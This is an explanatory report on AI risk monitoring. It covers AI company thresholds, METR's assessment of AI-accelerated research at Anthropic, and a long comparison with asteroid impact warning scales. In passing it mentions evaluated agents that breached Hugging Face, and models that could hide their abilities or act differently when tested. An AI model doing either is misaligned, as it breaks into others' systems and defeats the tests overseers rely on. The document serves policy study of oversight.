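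Under a company standard, OpenAI had held back a product it presumably wanted to sell, which counts for more than a high score for a written framework. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so it might have decided differently under more commercial pressure. Keeping a model from customers also does not make it safe inside the company. The agents that breached Hugging Face were still under evaluation at the time.

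Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress had more outside scrutiny. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest pace before AI contributed much to research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible reason for the speedup, as opposed to more computing power or other resources.

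For months it was unclear whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by more or less than a factor of two. In May METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about this kind of risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

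METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

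With uncertainty that wide, someone whose central estimate is 1.97 should think the true figure is almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. A commitment therefore has to cover the case where nobody can tell whether the threshold has been crossed. For instance, a company could promise to act once it sees a one-in-four chance that it has crossed the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

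The threshold may also have been a late warning. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the overall rate of progress, it must make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally to those improvements, the work must speed up by the square of that factor, to four to nine times its original pace. She stresses that this model is rough, but if it is even roughly right, AI was doing a great deal of the research well before the overall rate doubled. The speed of researchers' work would give an earlier warning, though it is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, but METR had already warned that such surveys are unreliable.

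Outsiders still can't check most of the case. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement. METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff, though it acknowledges that the companies it studies have given it access to their models and free use of them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should see the full report. Government inspectors bound to secrecy could also read it without giving anything to competitors, and one of the bills before Congress would place such inspectors inside the companies.

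Crossing the threshold does not seem to have committed Anthropic to slow down. Mengesha and colleagues report that since February 2026 its policy has made any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likewise concludes from its share prospectus that it will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a rival might take the lead if it slowed down alone. But the "then" in this if-then commitment depends on other companies, so no company can promise it by itself. Governments could make the commitment by setting the same threshold for every company.

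### Panic, neglect and missed signs

Agreed indicators give officials a reason to stay calm as well as a reason to act. Under a rule based on capabilities or incidents, the breach of Hugging Face would have triggered a response, but Jacob Coxon's resignation thread would not have, because it contained no new measurement even though it drew 169 million views. Scheduled tests also continue after news coverage fades, and the absence of problems is more reassuring when someone has tested for them.

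The most obvious weakness is that nobody may be watching for the right danger. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focused on familiar ones such as weapons and cyberattacks. Regular searches for unexpected behaviour and reports of near misses would help, since near misses can reveal unlisted dangers. Planners also have to replace old scenarios. The American set from the mid-2000s continued to shape planning long after the threats had changed.

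Companies and governments can also move a threshold as AI approaches it. Sometimes they should, because the early thresholds were guesses and some will prove too strict. A change is much more suspicious if it comes after a model has failed the test. Publishing each change with its reasons, and having someone outside the company approve it, would make it easier to tell whether the change was justified. Even people acting in good faith may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether AI has crossed it, and Mengesha and colleagues note that similar disputes have held up climate negotiations.

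Some dangers may arrive too quickly for governments to detect them and respond in time. If a government tests models every six months, and an ability takes three months to go from the first detectable sign to a serious danger, a test has only a 50% chance of falling within those three months. If the response takes two months to organise, the test has to fall within the first month to be useful, and the chance of that is about 17%. More frequent tests would improve those odds, but not if a model could hide its abilities during tests. Against dangers like these, only measures already in place help, such as secure test systems, limits on what agents can reach, and an agency with clear responsibility for the response.

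## How asteroid impacts went from a joke to routine monitoring

Governments already have regular measurements, agreed thresholds and a lead organisation for one unlikely catastrophe, an asteroid hitting the Earth. People often laughed at the astronomers who asked for such a system in the 1980s and 1990s.

### The giggle factor

Astronomers called this reaction the "giggle factor". The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* describes it as a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings as if they came from Chicken Little. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalled that people would laugh and ask, "Yeah, when was the last time?" (The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes the remark.)

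The last serious impact had been in 1908, when an object exploded over Tunguska, a remote part of Siberia. The Los Angeles Times notes that it might have destroyed St Petersburg if it had arrived five hours later. For events rarer than once in a lifetime, the time since the last one is a poor guide to the danger.

The physical evidence became much stronger from 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that clay from the time the dinosaurs died out was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. In 1991 geologists linked the extinction to a huge buried crater in Mexico. In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watched, and some left dark marks about as wide as the Earth. *Dealing with the impact hazard* (Morrison, 2002) lists both the dinosaur impact and the Jupiter collisions as data for modelling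 the effects of impacts.

Astronomers also compared the danger with familiar ones by calculating expected deaths per year. In the 1990s they estimated that an asteroid more than about 1.5 km wide hits the Earth once in several hundred thousand years and might kill a quarter of humanity. Assuming a one-in-500,000 chance each year and a population of 5.5 billion, the expected toll was about 2,750 deaths a year, comparable to the tolls from floods and earthquakes.

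Asteroid monitoring began before the subject was fully respectable, probably in part because it was so cheap. The US House of Representatives asked NASA to study the hazard, and in 1992 NASA published a plan for a survey. In 1995 it promised Congress it would identify all potentially dangerous objects by 2005. But in 2000 a British task force found NASA years behind schedule, largely because it was spending only $2 million a year, and American astronomers were still complaining about the "giggle factor".

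### What the surveys found

In 1998 NASA adopted a narrower goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide within ten years, and it reached that goal around 2010. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century, so the chance of an unexpected impact by one that size fell by about 90% without anyone having to deflect an asteroid.

Progress with smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By 2025 NASA had found a little under half of an estimated 25,000. It is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, for this search. The telescope's sunshade was ready in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). The telescope will launch in September 2027 at the earliest.

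The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. The agency's risk list has 2,221 objects with some chance of hitting Earth, usually a tiny one.

### Scares that changed the reporting

In March 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass about 46,000 km from the Earth in 2028, and that a collision was not entirely out of the question. Within a day, colleagues found the asteroid in old photographs and calculated that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) then offered to have experts check such predictions within 72 hours, before anyone publicised them.

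Reviewing calculations before announcing them did not prevent false alarms. In November 2000 astronomers announced, after a review, that the object 2000 SG344 had a 1-in-500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2030. The calculation was reasonable, but it did not include old archived images, which ruled out the impact almost immediately. Since 2002 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has published an automated list of possible impacts and updated it as observations arrive, so a new one can be listed without a special announcement.

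The IAU had also adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to give the public a single number for each possible impact. The table summarises the current version published by CNEOS, JPL's centre for tracking near-Earth objects.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery that gives the public no cause for concern |
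| 2–4 | An object that merits astronomers' attention. At 3 and 4 the chance of a collision is at least 1%, and the damage would be local (3) or regional (4) |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
| 8–10 | A certain collision with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

The first version of the Torino scale described ratings 2 to 4 as "events meriting concern". Astronomers toned down the wording in April 2005, after five years of often controversial warnings (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*). The descriptions of ratings 1 to 4 now include a statement that new observations will probably reduce the rating to 0. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, compared such a change in rating with updating the forecast of a storm's path (Rayl, 2005).

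The revision came four months after the most serious alert so far. In December 2004 astronomers gave the asteroid Apophis, which is more than 300 metres wide, a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 and a Torino rating of 4. The alert lasted only a few days, until astronomers found images of it taken three months before its discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

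### The Palermo scale

The Torino scale ignores how soon an impact would happen. Specialists use the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object at least as energetic will hit the Earth by the same date. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* gives the formula as

PS = log₁₀[P / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5).

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons of TNT. f is the background frequency, the yearly chance of an impact with at least that energy. A value of 0 means that the impact is as likely as the background risk, +2 means 100 times as likely, and −2 means a hundredth as likely. Values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring, and positive values generally merit some concern.

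On 18 February 2025 JPL gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 a 3.07% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, 7.84 years later, with an estimated energy of 7.7 megatons. The calculation is:

1. f = 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8) ≈ 0.00586 a year, or one impact every 170 years.
2. f × T = 0.00586 × 7.84 ≈ 0.0459.
3. P / (f × T) = 0.0307 / 0.0459 ≈ 0.67.
4. PS = log₁₀ 0.67 ≈ −0.18, the value that JPL published.

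Even at its peak, the risk from 2024 YR4 was only about two-thirds of the background risk. But this depends heavily on the formula for f. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting that month, gives an average interval of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size. With that figure, the asteroid's peak risk would have been about 20 times the background risk, and its Palermo value would have been +1.3. Base rates for asteroid impacts are measurable, but those for smaller asteroids are still quite uncertain.

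### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. The table shows how its rating changed. The figures come from Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), a review for NASA, and, for 20 February, from Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*.

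| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | Torino rating |
|---|---|---|
| Just after discovery | about 0.05% | 0 |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | 1 |
| 28 January | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The estimated chance of impact rose because new observations narrowed the range of places the asteroid could be, and the Earth was still within that range. Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line 1.3 million km long, and the Earth covers 13,000 km of it. The chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next observations shorten it to 200,000 km and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. An asteroid that will narrowly miss can therefore look more and more dangerous until shortly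 before astronomers rule out an impact.

On 4 February, two weeks before the impact probability peaked, Davide Farnocchia, the JPL engineer who gave the slide presentation, had said that he expected the probability to fall below 0.1%. But his simulations showed that it could also exceed 20%.

Astronomers had warned of a 3% chance of impact, so this was not a false alarm. Only Apophis and 2024 YR4 have reached a rating of 3 or more in the past 25 years. If their peak probabilities of 2.7% and 3.1% were accurate, the chance that both would miss was about 94%. The two misses therefore do not discredit the method, though they are too few to confirm it.

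The official response was proportionate. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which connects observatories and space agencies, must issue a warning when an object more than 10 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. On 29 January it issued its first warning outside an exercise, and it helped observers coordinate their use of large telescopes. The asteroid also met the guidelines for planning a space mission to deflect it. But the space agencies decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, because they would have better data by then and would lose little time.

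That decision carried some risk. If the asteroid had faded from view with a 10% chance of impact remaining, the agencies would have needed to act quickly. A NASA team later found that a spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 to inspect it, but the team's leader said nobody can yet prepare such a mission so quickly.

Better equipment might have prevented most of the alarm. According to Borzych, the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could have pinned down the asteroid's orbit within a week of discovery, but it collapsed in 2020. The only other suitable radar, in California, could have observed the asteroid for a few days over the holidays, but nobody alerted its operators in time.

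Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a small chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 for another year. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled this out, along with any impact on the Earth in the next 100 years.

### How the press and public took it

The headlines were more alarming than the articles. AFP's *'City killer' asteroid now has 3.1% chance of hitting Earth* (2025) reported that experts saw no need for alarm, and quoted one who said, "I'm not panicking." Borzych found that most coverage was factual, but one newspaper wrongly added several countries when it redrew a map of possible impact sites, and smaller papers copied the mistake. Journalists often asked why the probability kept changing. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss.

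Borzych judged the communication a success, but NASA commissioned that review of its own work, and it covered news reports and emails, not public opinion. NASA had asked other organisations to keep to its message and not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land. Such control could easily have caused mistrust, but outsiders could check the observations and probabilities, which were already public.

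Low ratings will probably become more common as new telescopes find more asteroids. Astronomers now rate two or three objects a year at 1, and some expect that to rise to one a month. Binzel thinks these will be "not particularly newsworthy" (*'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*). If newspapers still report each one as a possible city killer, readers may start to ignore the reports, as some people seem to ignore tornado warnings.

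### What AI monitoring can borrow

The most useful feature of asteroid monitoring to copy for AI risk is a threshold set in advance. The first response also cost little, since it was mainly more observations.

Independent checks also helped. JPL, ESA and an Italian group called NEODyS each calculated the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and their estimates peaked at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3% respectively. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the other two could continue. AI testing would also benefit if government institutes and private evaluators ran overlapping tests.

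But the three groups agreed so closely because they applied the same well-understood physics to the same public data. Nobody has equations that predict how an AI system will behave as it becomes more capable, and companies keep much of the evidence private. AI catastrophes also have no known background frequency, so a Palermo value for AI would currently be meaningless.

No one profits from asteroids on course for the Earth, and no company lobbied against the 1% threshold. AI developers, by contrast, have a strong interest in where governments set thresholds for AI risk. Asteroid monitoring also has no adversary, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test, and criminals may try to evade safeguards.

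Finally, asteroid surveys stay useful for much longer than AI safety tests. Astronomers who have measured an asteroid's orbit well can rule out an impact for a century, but a safety test of one AI model may reveal little about the model that replaces it six months later.

### Proposals for an AI scale

Several people have proposed public measures of AI danger. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT suggested estimating a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. In their experiments, weaker AI models tried to oversee considerably stronger ones in four games and succeeded about 9% to 52% of the time. This is a serious attempt to measure the risk instead of relying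 on intuition, but the result depends on whether the games resemble the real task of controlling an AI.

Anthropic based the AI safety levels it introduced in 2023 on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's levels are a form of if-then commitment and give no probability of disaster. The Swiss business school IMD set its "AI Safety Clock" at 29 minutes to midnight in 2024. The clock is easy to understand, but a minute on it does not correspond to any probability or amount of harm, so nobody can check whether the setting is right.

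A scale for incidents that have already happened would be easier to build. Nuclear regulators have used one since 1990, with ratings from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident such as Chernobyl. An AI version could rate reported incidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face, by the harm they caused and how many safeguards failed.
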